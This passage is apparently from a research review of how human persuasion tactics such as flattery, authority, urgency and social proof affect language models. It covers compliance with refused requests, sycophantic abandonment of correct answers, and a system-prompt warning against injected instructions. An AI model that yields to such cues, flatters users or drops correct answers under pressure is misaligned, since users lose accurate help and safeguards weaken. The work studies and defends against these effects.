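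Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has developed something that functions like a human sense of self, though they don't claim that it is conscious. But about three quarters of the shift also appeared when the model had no choice. They acknowledge that in people, a direct order usually removes most of the shift.

This pattern looks more like how people judge someone else's essay. In a 1967 experiment, Edward Jones and Victor Harris gave students essays for or against Fidel Castro and asked what the writers really thought. The students assumed that the writers believed what they had written, even when told that the side had been assigned. The effect was stronger when the writers had chosen their side. GPT-4o may have treated its own transcript the same way. In human writing, an author who chose to praise a leader usually does approve of him, so higher ratings are a likely continuation.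 If this is the explanation, choice would affect the ratings even if the model had no sense of self.

### A letter and a reply

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) object in a letter to *PNAS*, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, that the context window isn't a rival hypothesis, because everything a model does in a conversation depends on the text in its context window. An effect of the word "choose" is therefore a context effect too. They add that arbitrary changes in wording and format often alter a model's output, and that nobody takes those changes as signs of a self.

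They also repeated the first study three times, with either the model or the user supplying the essay. They used the chat website, then a programming interface, and finally a single block of text with a label for each author. The ratings followed the essay's position in every version, including when the user had supplied all of the text.

This independently replicates the basic effect and shows that the model doesn't need to have written the essay. The shift could still be larger when the model is the author, and ruling that out would require comparing the sizes of the shifts. Cummins and colleagues also go too far in suggesting that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's. Chat software labels each turn, so a model has the information to tell the two apart, and the letter doesn't show that it ignores the labels. More importantly, the letter repeats only the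 first study, so it doesn't test the effect of choice.

In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues deny that they treated GPT-4o as human. They write that they had described its behaviour as mimicry and had said that the results don't indicate sentience. They also present new data that they say invalidate the evidence in Cummins et al.'s letter.

An experiment that combined the two designs would be more useful than further argument about the word "dissonance". Either the model or the user would supply the essay, and the prompt would describe the author's side as chosen or assigned. If choice increases the shift only for the model's own essays, Lehr and colleagues' interpretation becomes much stronger. If it also does so for the user's essays, the model is probably inferring the author's opinion and carrying it over to its own ratings. Researchers should repeat the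 experiment on several models and with essays about less famous people, because the original result comes from one model and one politician.

### A motive for consistency, or only consistent output

A motive for consistency should make a model's second answer resemble its first and make the model slower to abandon a position under criticism. Kumaran and colleagues found that their models weighted opposing advice much more heavily than supporting advice, and more heavily than its stated accuracy justified. They attribute this to a separate sensitivity to contradiction, which works alongside "a drive to maintain consistency with prior commitments". That may be right, but a drive that one dissenting message can overcome so easily is weaker than the human wish to have been right all along.

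After refusing a request, four of the nine models in Jordan's experiment became more willing to grant a smaller version of it, while three became less willing. The increase is unexpected if models tend to be consistent, because one refusal should then make another more likely. Jordan proposes that a model stays consistent with the reason it gave for refusing. This could explain both results, but it could explain almost any result unless someone sorts the reasons before seeing the second reply. A judge could read only the first refusal and predict whether the stated reason also applies to the smaller request. If the predictions matched the second replies across all nine models, that would be good evidence that models stay consistent with their reasons and don't merely repeat their last kind of answer.

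The effect also seems to last only while the earlier exchange is in the model's context. If a user starts a new conversation with the memory feature off, the model's compliance returns to its ordinary rate. In Freedman and Fraser's experiments, by contrast, people who had agreed to a small request were more likely to agree to a larger one from a stranger days later.

On present evidence, models often produce consistent output, but the results can be explained without assuming that models want to be consistent. How much they differ from people in this respect depends partly on which theory of human consistency is right. According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people work out their attitudes by looking at their own behaviour, much as an observer would. If that fully explained human consistency, a model that inferred its opinion from its own transcript would be doing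 something quite similar.

In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave participants an inert pill before they wrote an essay against their own views. Those who expected the pill to make them tense changed their views much less, even though they had freely chosen to write. Apparently they blamed the pill for their discomfort. This is good evidence that discomfort causes some of the change in people. The Wharton researchers and Lehr's team measured only what the models wrote, so their experiments couldn't detect an internal state that plays a similar role.

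## What happens when the model recognises the attempt

People respond differently to a compliment or a deadline once they see it as an attempt to persuade them. Some newer models seem to do the same, according to the Wharton researchers, but most of the evidence that recognition causes the change is anecdotal.

### Discounting and reactance in people

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, proposed that people learn what persuaders want and how they try to get it, and use this knowledge to cope with them. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe this knowledge as familiarity with common marketing tactics and assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve. Suppose a shop assistant tells a customer that a jacket suits him, and he then remembers that she earns commission. He now learns more from the compliment about the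 assistant than about the jacket. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, call this a change of meaning, which may lead to resistance. The customer might still buy the jacket because it fits.

Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues pooled 61 papers on labels that disclose sponsored content. The labels increased people's resistance and lowered their opinion of the brand. A broader meta-analysis, *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), found that people who recognise a tactic usually judge the marketer less favourably, but that results vary considerably.

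Reactance is a stronger response. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel someone is taking away their freedom to choose want to restore it. They may then do the opposite of what they are told, which psychologists call a boomerang effect. Fransen and colleagues note that this can happen even when the advice is in the person's interest.

The two responses should lead to different compliance rates. Someone who merely discounts a compliment should act as if they had never received it, while someone who feels pushed should comply even less often. In the 2026 Wharton test of liking, the compliance rate in the control condition was 19%, so a model that recognised the flattery and discounted it should comply about 19% of the time, and one that reacted against it should comply less than that.

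However, a compliance rate below the control wouldn't prove reactance. A user who flatters a model before asking about a controlled substance may be expecting a refusal, which is a reason to trust them less. A model could comply less often for that reason, without anything like a wish for freedom. Repeating the test with a harmless request would help distinguish the two explanations, because flattery would then be little reason for suspicion.

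### Reasoning that names the flattery

Models are trained on a great deal of writing about persuasion, probably including summaries of Cialdini's book, so they probably have knowledge of the tactics. Meincke and colleagues report that the models in their 2026 study sometimes applied this knowledge during a conversation. In the liking test, one model wrote in its reasoning, "The user is trying to butter me up".

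The researchers don't say how often the models recognised the attempt, or how often they complied when they did. Across all conversations, the compliment raised compliance by 7 percentage points.

Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan in an interview that models that detect a tactic "rebel against it and do the opposite". Their remark draws on a great many conversations they had run with models, and probably describes prompts that the team tried and then replaced. The behaviour sounds like reactance, but they gave no rates, so it isn't clear whether compliance fell below the control rate.

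Counting how often the models identified the flattery in their reasoning would change how to read the published rise in compliance from 19% to 26%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they identified it in a fifth of conversations and complied in only 5% of those. To reach the overall rate of 26%, they would have to comply in about 31% of the rest. The 7-point rise would then be an average of two opposite effects, because flattery would raise compliance by 12 points when the models missed it and lower it by 14 when they noticed.

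Even with a count, it would be hard to tell whether recognition caused the refusals. A model already likely to refuse might cite the flattery as its reason. Researchers could test this by adding a notice that the next message contains flattery before both flattering and plain messages. If recognition contributes to refusals, the notice should lower compliance more for the flattering messages than for the plain ones.

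A model can also mention a cue without recognising it as a tactic. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, asked DeepSeek-R1 to choose a stainless-steel pan for deep frying. It chose one for its three-layer construction and high oven-safe temperature. When the researchers added bestseller labels to a different pan, the model chose that one and cited the labels in its reasoning. It took them as evidence of quality, so the change of meaning that Fransen and colleagues describe did not happen.

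This example also complicates a claim by Meincke and colleagues, who suggested that susceptibility operates below the level of a model's explicit reasoning, because here it was visible in that reasoning. One example can't settle the matter, and the Wharton study can't either, because it had no condition with reasoning switched off.

### When pressure backfires

The recruitment test by Tang and colleagues comes closer to measuring a boomerang effect. They gave each model five candidates for a job. The best candidate met all three requirements, and the others met two. They then added a note to one of the weaker candidates and checked whether the model still chose the best. Some notes applied time pressure, for example by mentioning a competing offer that called for a quick decision.

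The urgency didn't help the weaker candidates. All four larger models became more accurate: GPT-4o by 4 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 6.5, Gemini 3 Pro by 7 and DeepSeek-R1 by 8. Tang and colleagues conclude only that urgency failed to deceive the models, but their figures suggest that it may have made the models less likely to choose those candidates.

They also report how many choices stayed the same after they added the note. For every model except Gemini 3 Pro, the share of choices that changed equals the rise in accuracy, so every changed choice must have moved from a weaker candidate to the best one. Random variation would have moved some choices the other way.

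Another explanation is that a sensible recruiter might prefer someone else to a candidate with a competing offer, who may turn the job down. The result also isn't stable, because in a separate test on GPT-4o the same kind of note lowered accuracy by 1 point. Four smaller models improved by 19 to 23 points, but their scores without the notes were unusually low, possibly because of a problem with that set of candidates.

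Some of the shopping results are consistent with the model recognising a tactic, including Claude Sonnet 4.6's tendency to avoid low stock and aggressive claims, and the slight penalty for a "Sponsored" badge. But none of these experiments recorded whether the model had identified a tactic, so they can't confirm that recognition caused the results.

### Do newer models resist better?

Knowledge at Wharton presents it as good news that newer models appear harder to sway. The lift fell from 39 points to 16 between the two Wharton studies. Different starting rates can't explain the fall, because the pooled control rates were almost the same and the pooled odds ratio also fell, from 5.2 to 1.9. But so much else changed between the studies that the newer models may not explain all of it.

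A fair comparison would use the same requests, scoring rules and judge for every model. It would test models of similar size from one company, such as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, and run the newer model both with and without reasoning if its settings allow.

Choosing fair prompts is harder. Reusing the 2025 prompts would favour the newer model, because the researchers had adjusted them for the older one and some have been public since July 2025, so a company could have trained its model on them. Writing new prompts for each model would avoid this only if the researchers put the same effort into each. The best design would run both sets of prompts on both models, to show whether a newer model resists persuasion in general or only familiar wording.

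Jordan's door-in-the-face experiment did give three generations of Anthropic's Opus models the same test, and the newest was also the most responsive.

Tang and colleagues ran two generations of Google's Gemini Pro on the same tasks. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when a worse option carried a cue.

| Task and cue | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
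| Paper review, authority | 32.5 | 38.0 |
| Paper review, popularity | 25.5 | 12.0 |
| Shopping, authority | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Shopping, popularity | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| Recruitment, authority | 20.5 | 42.0 |
| Recruitment, prestigious background | 10.5 | none (gained 0.5) |

Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model, did clearly better than the older one on two rows and worse on two. In recruitment, it chose the best candidate 83.5% of the time without the authority cue, compared with 64.5% for the older model. An authority's endorsement of the wrong candidate removed this advantage, lowering the scores to 41.5% and 44%.

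Small differences between the models in these figures mean little. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy in recruitment before any cue was added should have been roughly constant, but it ranged from 56.5% to 91% depending on which cue the researchers were about to add.

Tang and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, with a counterpart trained to reason. When shown an authority cue, the reasoning model lost fewer points than Qwen2.5-14B in paper review (21 against 27) but more in recruitment (13 against 3). It also lost more in shopping when shown a popularity cue (21 against 16). Reasoning halved conformity in the Asch-style experiment by Soffer and colleagues, but it did not consistently reduce the effect of the cues here.

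### Developers' written rules

A model may resist a cue because its developer trained it to. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training and states that its content directly shapes what Claude does. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior".

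Developer guidance makes a model's resistance harder to compare with a person's. People who bristle at a pushy salesperson usually haven't read a rule about it. A model that refuses a user who claims to be a doctor could be imitating suspicious people in its training text, or following guidance its developer wrote for such cases. Comparing the model before and after it was trained on that guidance would help separate these explanations. The Wharton study can't show how well Anthropic's current constitution works, because Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, three months before it published that constitution in January 2026.

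Good rules of this kind are hard to write. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi lists the handling of claimed authority among the questions the constitution raises. A simple rule to ignore every unverified credential, deadline and emotional appeal would fail a frightened parent who writes that a child has just swallowed some tablets, because the model would ignore an urgent message that is probably true.

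A better rule would distinguish cues by what they can reasonably change. Urgency is a reason to put the most important advice first, and distress is a reason to be gentle, but neither makes dangerous instructions safer to give. A credential, however, can help show whether the user has a legitimate need.

### Warning the model in advance

Psychologists call it forewarning when people learn beforehand that someone will try to persuade them. According to Fransen and colleagues, it works better when some time passes before the message arrives, because people can prepare counterarguments. A model does nothing between reading a warning and reading the message that follows, so the warning can only help by changing how the model processes the message.

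Tang and colleagues tested a warning in GPT-4o's system prompt. They told the model to make up its own mind before considering popular opinion, to check experts' claims and not to give too much weight to famous names. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy GPT-4o lost to each cue.

| Task and cue | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Paper review, authority | 10.0 | 3.5 |
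| Paper review, popularity | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Recruitment, authority | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| Recruitment, prestigious background | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Shopping, authority | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Shopping, popularity | 19.5 | 8.5 |

A warning of a few sentences reduced the average loss from about 11 points to 4. Popularity still caused a loss of 8.5 points in shopping, about as much as authority caused there without any warning.

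The warning names most of the cues in the table, so the results don't show whether it would help against others. It doesn't mention urgency or scarcity. In the main shopping test, marketing phrases such as flash sales and low-stock notices lowered GPT-4o's score by 18 points, more than twice the drop from authority, but Tang and colleagues report no result for these phrases with the warning.

They also trained two smaller models further on recruitment, using 50 examples with written explanations, some of which gave reasons for disregarding the cues. They then tested the models on 150 other examples. An authority cue lowered the reasoning model's accuracy by 12.7 points before this training and by 5.3 after it. For Qwen2.5-14B, the drop shrank only from 3.3 points to 2, which could easily be chance with so few test cases. Qwen also became about 7 points more accurate without an authority cue,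 so it had partly just become better at choosing candidates.

Both methods are easier for a company to apply than removing an authority direction from a model's activations, as Kumar and Chopra did. A warning doesn't require access to the model's internal workings.

### What a warning can cost

Tang and colleagues always put the cue on a worse option, so a model that ignored it would have lost nothing. Real endorsements and sales figures are sometimes informative, but the published results with the warning include no trials in which the best option carried the cue. They also give only changes in accuracy, so they don't show whether the warning made GPT-4o worse at choosing between options with no cues.

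The break-even calculation used for the physician's endorsements also gives a rough estimate of when ignoring endorsements would be a mistake in paper review. GPT-4o chose the best paper 94% of the time without a cue, so a correct endorsement could raise its accuracy by at most 6 points, while a wrong one lowered it by 10. Endorsements would therefore help the unwarned model overall if they were correct more than 62.5% of the time.

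In recruitment, GPT-4o started at 82% accuracy, so a correct recommendation could add up to 18 points, while a wrong one lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. Recommendations could therefore be useful overall even if they identified the best candidate only 32% of the time. A warning to ignore recommendations is likely to reduce accuracy more on tasks where the model is less accurate on its own.

The drawback was clearer when Vijjini and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to avoid bias towards rank, because the model then almost never changed its position.

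In one line of their warning, Tang and colleagues tell the model not to treat instructions or system messages as inherently binding. This is meant to protect against commands hidden in a product description or a CV, but in a real product it could also lead the model to ignore a customer's spending limit in the shop's own system message. A safer version would distinguish between instructions from the company running the agent and text the agent finds while working.

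The advice to verify experts' claims also has limited value when a model cannot check them. In these tests, GPT-4o could only accept, discount or ignore an endorsement. An agent with a search tool could look up whether a paper had been a finalist for an award, and use the endorsement only if it was true. To find out whether this works better than a warning, researchers would have to include true endorsements as well as false ones, and count how often the agent checks.

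## Which effects depend on the model's human-like style

Meincke and colleagues call the models' responses to these cues "parahuman", meaning that the models act as if they were human despite lacking human experience. Nearly all of the models talk like people, which may be part of the reason the cues work. If it is, a model with the same knowledge and a plainer style should be harder to influence. Most of the evidence on authority contradicts this prediction, and there is too little evidence on most of the other principles to test it.

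### Three kinds of human-like style

"Human-like style" can mean at least three things, and researchers can change each of them separately.

A user can address the model as a person, for example by thanking it, asking it for a favour or complaining about a bad day, or can send a request that looks like a form or a line of data. A prompt can also give the model a human role, such as a student or a nurse. Unlike an assistant, a person in such a role can have relatives, colleagues and a boss. The model can also have a warm, agreeable manner, which it acquires in post-training and brings to every conversation, even when the user sends only data.

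A user can be friendly to a model without treating it as human. In the 2025 liking test, the user was friendly to GPT-4o mini but praised it as a machine, and the model still complied more often with the insult request.

### Three explanations and what they predict

The simplest explanation is that the cues work because people in human-written text often defer to experts and return favours, and a model that has learned to continue such text will tend to do the same. If so, a cue should work even on a model without post-training, as long as the prompt resembles text in which people respond to that cue.

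Another explanation is that post-training makes models agreeable. Raters reward polite, cooperative answers, so the model learns to give way to people who seem to want something. If so, the cues should have little effect before post-training and more effect on warmer models. Meincke and colleagues combine the two explanations. They think models learn the social patterns from text, and that human feedback then trains them further to give in to social pressure.

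A model might also simulate a character, continuing the text as a particular sort of person or assistant would. The effect of an appeal should then depend on the character. For example, an appeal to help a sister may work if the prompt casts the model as a student, but it should fail if the prompt casts the model as a ticket machine.

| Change | Patterns in human text | Agreeableness | Simulated character |
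|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model before post-training | Effect remains | Effect mostly disappears | Effect remains if the text suggests a suitable character |
| Train the model to be curt | Little change | Smaller effect | Depends on whether a curt character would give way |
| Send the request as data | Smaller effect, unless similar data in the training text carried the cue | Little change | Smaller effect, because no person seems to be involved |
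| Replace a human role with a machine's | Little change if the cue's wording stays the same | Little change | No effect for cues that need feelings or relatives |

The three explanations overlap, because a model learns its characters from text and post-training makes one of those characters the default. A single result will therefore rarely rule out two of the explanations.

The two explanations are hard to separate using the evidence on majorities of people and AIs. If a model plays an AI assistant, other AIs are its peers, and their behaviour should count as social proof. The test by Soffer and colleagues fits this, because models that answered without reasoning followed AI peers more often than human ones. However, Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that only surveys of people have an effect. That fits the text explanation better, since human writing mostly shows people following other people,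 not AIs.

### Roles and data in the Wharton prompts

In the examples Meincke and colleagues published in 2026, the prompts for authority, liking, social proof and unity cast the model as a student. The prompts for commitment and reciprocity give it no role. The scarcity prompt is a request in a format that programs use to exchange data, not conversation.

The student role appears in both the control and the cue version, so it can't have caused the lift, though the lift may still depend on it. The sister in the unity prompt can only matter if the model is playing someone who has a sister, and the famous scientist in the authority prompt also approaches the student, not an assistant. By contrast, the compliment in the liking prompt and the remark about what students do in the social proof prompt would make sense without the role. Researchers could delete the role from both versions of those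 two prompts and see whether the lift changes. The published examples don't include this comparison.

A human role isn't always necessary for the cues to work. In the 2025 study, the published insult prompts gave GPT-4o mini no such role, and all seven cues raised its compliance. But the role may still have added to the increases in compliance found in 2026, because those cues were different and the newer models may respond differently.

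Comparing the principles within the 2026 study is little help in judging the role's effect, because the four that used the role had lifts of 7 to 22 points and the three that didn't had lifts of 7 to 36. The role also doesn't explain why so many control prompts did worse than the bare question, since the social proof control included the role and did better.

A better design varies the role and the cue independently, as Belotti and colleagues did with a human role and promised payments.

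The scarcity result is the best evidence on whether the effects depend on addressing the model as a person. Compliance rose when the request included a countdown, although the request didn't resemble one person talking to another. In the published example, the model's answer was also data. Some of the increase may come from the added technical detail instead of the countdown, but in either case compliance rose without a conversational plea.

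A plea might even have worked less well on these models, since the researchers found that newer models tend to resist open time pressure. If so, a human-like style can weaken a cue by making it easier to recognise as persuasion. The researchers gave no rates for a conversational version, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### Models before and after post-training

Companies rarely let outsiders test the "base model" of a commercial system, which is the version before post-training, but several developers of open models publish theirs. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models through intermediate stages of post-training to the released assistants.

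Yao and colleagues used four sets of multiple-choice questions and placed one line before each question claiming that a particular option was the answer. They attributed the claim to the user, a professor who specialised in the topic, a stranger, or someone who is almost always wrong about such things. The prompt ended with "Answer:" so that a base model could complete it as ordinary text, and they recorded the probability of each answer letter.

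They had a good reason for not just counting changed answers. A model changes its answer only if the claim moves it further than its own answer was ahead, and post-training tends to make models more certain. Yao and colleagues therefore measured the lead and the movement separately:

gap = ln(probability of the model's own answer ÷ probability of the suggested answer)

push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim

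Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%, a ratio of 3. Its post-trained version gives them 95% and 1%, a ratio of 95. If a professor's claim divides both ratios by 5, the base model's ratio falls to 0.6 and it switches to the suggested answer. The post-trained model's ratio falls to 19 and it keeps its own answer. The claim lowers the log of the ratio by ln 5, or about 1.6, in both models. Post-training has only made the model more certain, but counting switches alone would make it seem less deferential.

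Every base model gave different weight to different sources, in the same order as its post-trained versions did. A professor's claim, for example, moved the base models more than an unreliable person's. Post-training only changed the size of these differences. A base model has no trained assistant manner, and in this test it was completing a quiz rather than talking to anyone. These results are the best evidence that deference to expertise comes from patterns in human text.

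By contrast, Yao and colleagues found that when the user objected after the model had answered, every post-trained model abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did, even when the two were equally certain. Base models mostly kept their answers. The user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or an alternative. When the objection named another option, most post-trained models abandoned high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones.

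Agreeableness explains this well, but a bare objection isn't one of Cialdini's cues, because it mentions no expert, majority or favour. The result suggests that sycophancy and deference to authority have partly separate origins, as Kumar and Chopra also concluded from their source and user directions.

Post-training made models' answers less stable under objection. This is evidence against explaining commitment effects by a trained assistant's wish to appear consistent, which should have made the answers more stable. Base models may keep an answer merely because repeating what is already in the text is a likely continuation, which is also the pattern explanation for the foot-in-the-door result.

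Other comparisons are less consistent. Yao and colleagues cite work by Genadi and colleagues in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave in to a bare challenge about half the time. They also cite Gupta and colleagues, who concluded that base models "barely cave" and that alignment training makes them susceptible. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the different formats researchers have used to put base models into conversation. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) also reviews mixed results, including a comparison of three families of open models that found no clear effect of post-training.

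Both explanations may be partly right. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied attention heads, components that move information from one part of the text to another. The heads that carry a stated opinion were already active in the base model. The average effect of the ten strongest was more than twice as large in the instruction-tuned version (0.116 against 0.051 on the study's scale), while the components that retrieve the answer had hardly changed. Post-training seems to have amplified a pattern the model had already learned.

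Comparing a base model with a post-trained one can't isolate the effect of a warm manner, because post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions and take turns in a conversation, and any of these could change how it responds to an opinion. Researchers also can't simply repeat the Wharton test on a base model, because it hasn't been trained to refuse and so there is no refusal for a cue to overcome.

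### Removing the assistant persona

Kumar and Chopra tried to remove the assistant persona from post-trained models. They took a model's average activations while it acted as its default assistant and subtracted its average activations while it fully played other characters. The difference was an assistant direction, which they removed in the same way as the source and user directions.

In Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1, this hardly changed how often the models followed wrong claims. Compliance changed by less than 1 point in each model when a verified source endorsed the wrong answer, and by less than 3 points when an expert user did. In the expert-user case, it rose in two of the three models. Removing the source direction had a far larger effect. Deference to a source in these models therefore doesn't seem to be a side effect of playing the assistant.

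OLMo-2 was the exception. Removing its assistant direction at layer 22 lowered compliance with sources by 70 points, slightly more than removing the source direction did (66), while compliance with users fell by only 6.5 points. But a later test on 47 questions tried layer 22 among others, and even at the most effective layer, removing the assistant direction lowered compliance with the same kind of note by less than 1 point. Kumar and Chopra acknowledge that some of their other OLMo-2 runs gave conflicting results and that they haven't reconciled the settings, so it isn't clear yet whether OLMo-2 works differently.

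In a separate check, taking the assistant's share out of the source direction made removal somewhat less effective in all four models. Qwen3.5's compliance, for example, fell from 87% to 21% instead of 14%. Kumar and Chopra point out that most of the effect remained, but the source and assistant directions are almost at right angles, so geometry alone would predict almost no change.

The method also removes less than "human-like style" suggests, because it takes out only what distinguishes the default assistant from other characters. Traits they share, such as taking part in a conversation and responding to what someone wants, cancel out in the subtraction and stay in the model. The experiment is therefore good evidence against one version of the character explanation, that the model defers because it is playing the helpful assistant in particular. It doesn't show how a model with no character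 at all would behave, and it covers only factual claims, not refusals.

### A model that only chooses

Jev, made by TypeSafe AI, receives a question and some options and returns a choice with a probability for each option. It doesn't write replies. Buecheler and colleagues gave it the same shopping prompts they gave the chat models, in 49,824 queries. The table compares the price-equivalents of five cues for headphones.

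| Cue | Jev | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a few left in stock | 0.3% | 0 or less | 1.6% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 1.5% | 1.6% | 19.8% |
| Best-selling, over 10,000 customers | 2.0% | 1.8% | 12.9% |
| #1 best-selling, over 100,000 customers | 15.4% | 8.0% | 21.4% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 returns it" | 0% | 7.6% | 22.3% |

Most of the cues did not sway Jev, but the strongest best-seller claim did. It was worth 15.4% on headphones and 12.6% on coffee machines. Social proof can therefore affect a shopping model that writes no replies.

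Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a conversational model, yet its first three figures are almost the same as Jev's, so the fact that Jev doesn't talk is unlikely to explain why it resists the other cues. Buecheler and colleagues describe Jev's profile as unlike that of any text model they tested, but apart from the two phrasings of the return rate, the clearest difference from Claude Sonnet is that Jev gave more weight to the strongest claim. They don't attribute Jev's results to its training or its architecture.

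Jev's resistance to the expert recommendation was only partial. At equal prices, it chose the recommended headphones every time, but it would not pay much more for them. When the audio experts recommended a coffee machine instead, Jev never chose it in 144 trials, so it was even more sensitive than GPT-4o to whether the expert's field was relevant.

The figures also depend on product order and input format. With the strongest claim on the first product, Jev kept choosing that product even at a 26% premium, the highest tested. With the claim on the second product, it stopped choosing that product at a premium of about 4%. In an earlier run, Buecheler and colleagues passed the product details as structured data instead of a chat prompt, and the value of the claim about 10,000 customers rose from 2.0% to 10.8%. The less conversational format went with a stronger effect, though this result covers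 only one cue on one model.

### Training a model to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) came closer to changing only a model's style. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 3,667 replies to sound warmer, telling it to keep the meaning and the facts. They then trained two Llama models, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

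The warm models' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher than the original models' on medical exam questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on resisting conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Ibrahim and colleagues report increases of 10 to 30 points in their abstract, but they estimate an average effect of 7.4 points across models and tasks.

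To check whether any further training would have reduced accuracy, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The researchers acknowledge that the cold replies may differ from the warm ones in more than warmth. A system prompt asking for warmth also tended to reduce accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than that of training on warm replies.

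When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the message contained neither a belief nor an emotion, the gap was about 7 points. About 4 points of the increase therefore come from agreeing with users more readily, as the agreeableness explanation predicts, while the other 7 appear even when the user states no belief to agree with.

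Some of the study's messages resemble Cialdini's principle of liking, although the study doesn't test his principles directly. In one set, the user expressed closeness to the model, and in another, admiration or deference. The gap between the warm and original models narrowed from 7.4 points to 5.2 after admiration or deference, but it should have widened if a warm manner made a model more responsive to praise. Closeness made no significant difference. Sadness widened the gap to 11.9 points, but it isn't one of Cialdini's principles.

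The warm models also refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a warmer manner doesn't seem to weaken refusals by itself. The requests didn't include compliments or favours, however, and these results don't show whether warmth makes a refusal easier to overturn with them.

### The evidence for each principle

The table shows whether the evidence supports or opposes the idea that each principle works only with a given kind of style.

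| Principle | Being addressed as a person | Playing a human role | A warm, agreeable manner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed for cited sources; mixed for users' own claims; untested for refusals |
| Social proof | Untested | Opposed | Opposed for shopping; otherwise untested |
| Scarcity | Opposed for deadlines | Opposed | Untested |
| Liking | Untested | Opposed | Weakly opposed for factual accuracy; untested for refusals |
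| Reciprocity | Untested | Opposed | Untested |
| Commitment | Untested | Opposed | Untested |
| Unity | Untested | Opposed for a claim of kinship | Untested |

The middle column is less conclusive than it looks. For most of the principles, it relies on the insult requests to GPT-4o mini, which show that a cue can work without a human role but don't rule out that a role affects how well it works. For reciprocity, the cue raised compliance by only about 10 points.

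The evidence is best for authority because researchers have tested it on base models, in plain text and with the persona removed. The effect of a user's own claim is harder to classify, because removing the assistant direction barely changed it, but post-training amplifies the components that carry a stated opinion.

The data-format prompt for scarcity was about a deadline, not low stock. Low stock had so little value for both Jev and the chat models that there is hardly any effect for human-like style to explain.

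Liking and reciprocity seem most likely to depend on the model's human-like style, because a compliment or a favour needs someone to receive it. Geng and colleagues' phrases about patience and past help had large effects, but the published example addresses the model as a person would address a colleague, and nobody compared it with an impersonal version. Praise can also be impersonal, such as a five-star rating in a feedback field.

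Commitment might depend the least on a human-like style. If it works by pattern continuation, a base model that has just completed a mild insult should be more likely to complete a stronger one, even without a user. Unity is the hardest to judge because its two Wharton tests used very different methods, and only the one involving a sister needs a human role to make sense.

### An experiment that varies only the style

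None of these studies changes only a model's style and then measures the effect of each principle. *More Than Just Style* (2026) describes a design that researchers could adapt. Differently trained versions of a model get the same tasks and output requirements, which isolates the effect of a trained personality. They then get instructions that reinforce or oppose the training, to test how much of the effect remains.

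For Cialdini's principles, the request could again be "Call me a jerk". Researchers would vary three things independently:

- **Address:** the request arrives as a friendly message or as fields in a data record with the same content.
- **Role:** the model plays a human receptionist or an automated reception desk.
- **Manner:** the model has had further training on warm replies or on curt ones, rewritten from the same conversations.

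Each of the eight combinations would need a cue and a control prompt for all seven principles, or 112 conditions. The quantity of interest is the difference between two lifts:

dependence on style = lift with the human-like style − lift with the plain style

Suppose that a compliment raises a warm model's compliance from 20% to 50%, and a curt model's from 10% to 25%. The curt model's lift is half as large, at 15 points rather than 30, but this overstates how much the effect depends on warmth, because the curt model also starts from a lower rate. The odds ratios are much closer, at 4 for the warm model and 3 for the curt one. If the curt model's odds ratio had also been 4, its lift would have been about 21 points. So about 9 points of the 15-point gap between the lifts come from the curt model's lower starting rate, and only about 6 from its weaker response to the compliment. Researchers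 should report both the lift and the odds ratio, and try to find requests that the two models comply with equally often when there is no compliment.

With 500 conversations per condition, the experiment would need 56,000 conversations, fewer than half as many as the 2026 Wharton study. Pooling the results for each kind of style over the other two gives a margin of error of about 4 points on a difference between lifts. That is small enough to detect whether a lift the size of commitment's or unity's shrinks by half, but too large for liking or reciprocity, where half of a 7-point lift is 3.5 points. Each cue would also need several wordings.

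The three explanations would then predict different results. If agreeableness matters most, the curt model should show smaller lifts for every cue that comes from the user, whatever the format. If the model is simulating a character, flattery and kinship should fail on the automated desk, while an expert's assurance might still work. If the model is following patterns in text, the data format should weaken praise and favours, which seldom appear in data records, more than deadlines, which often do.
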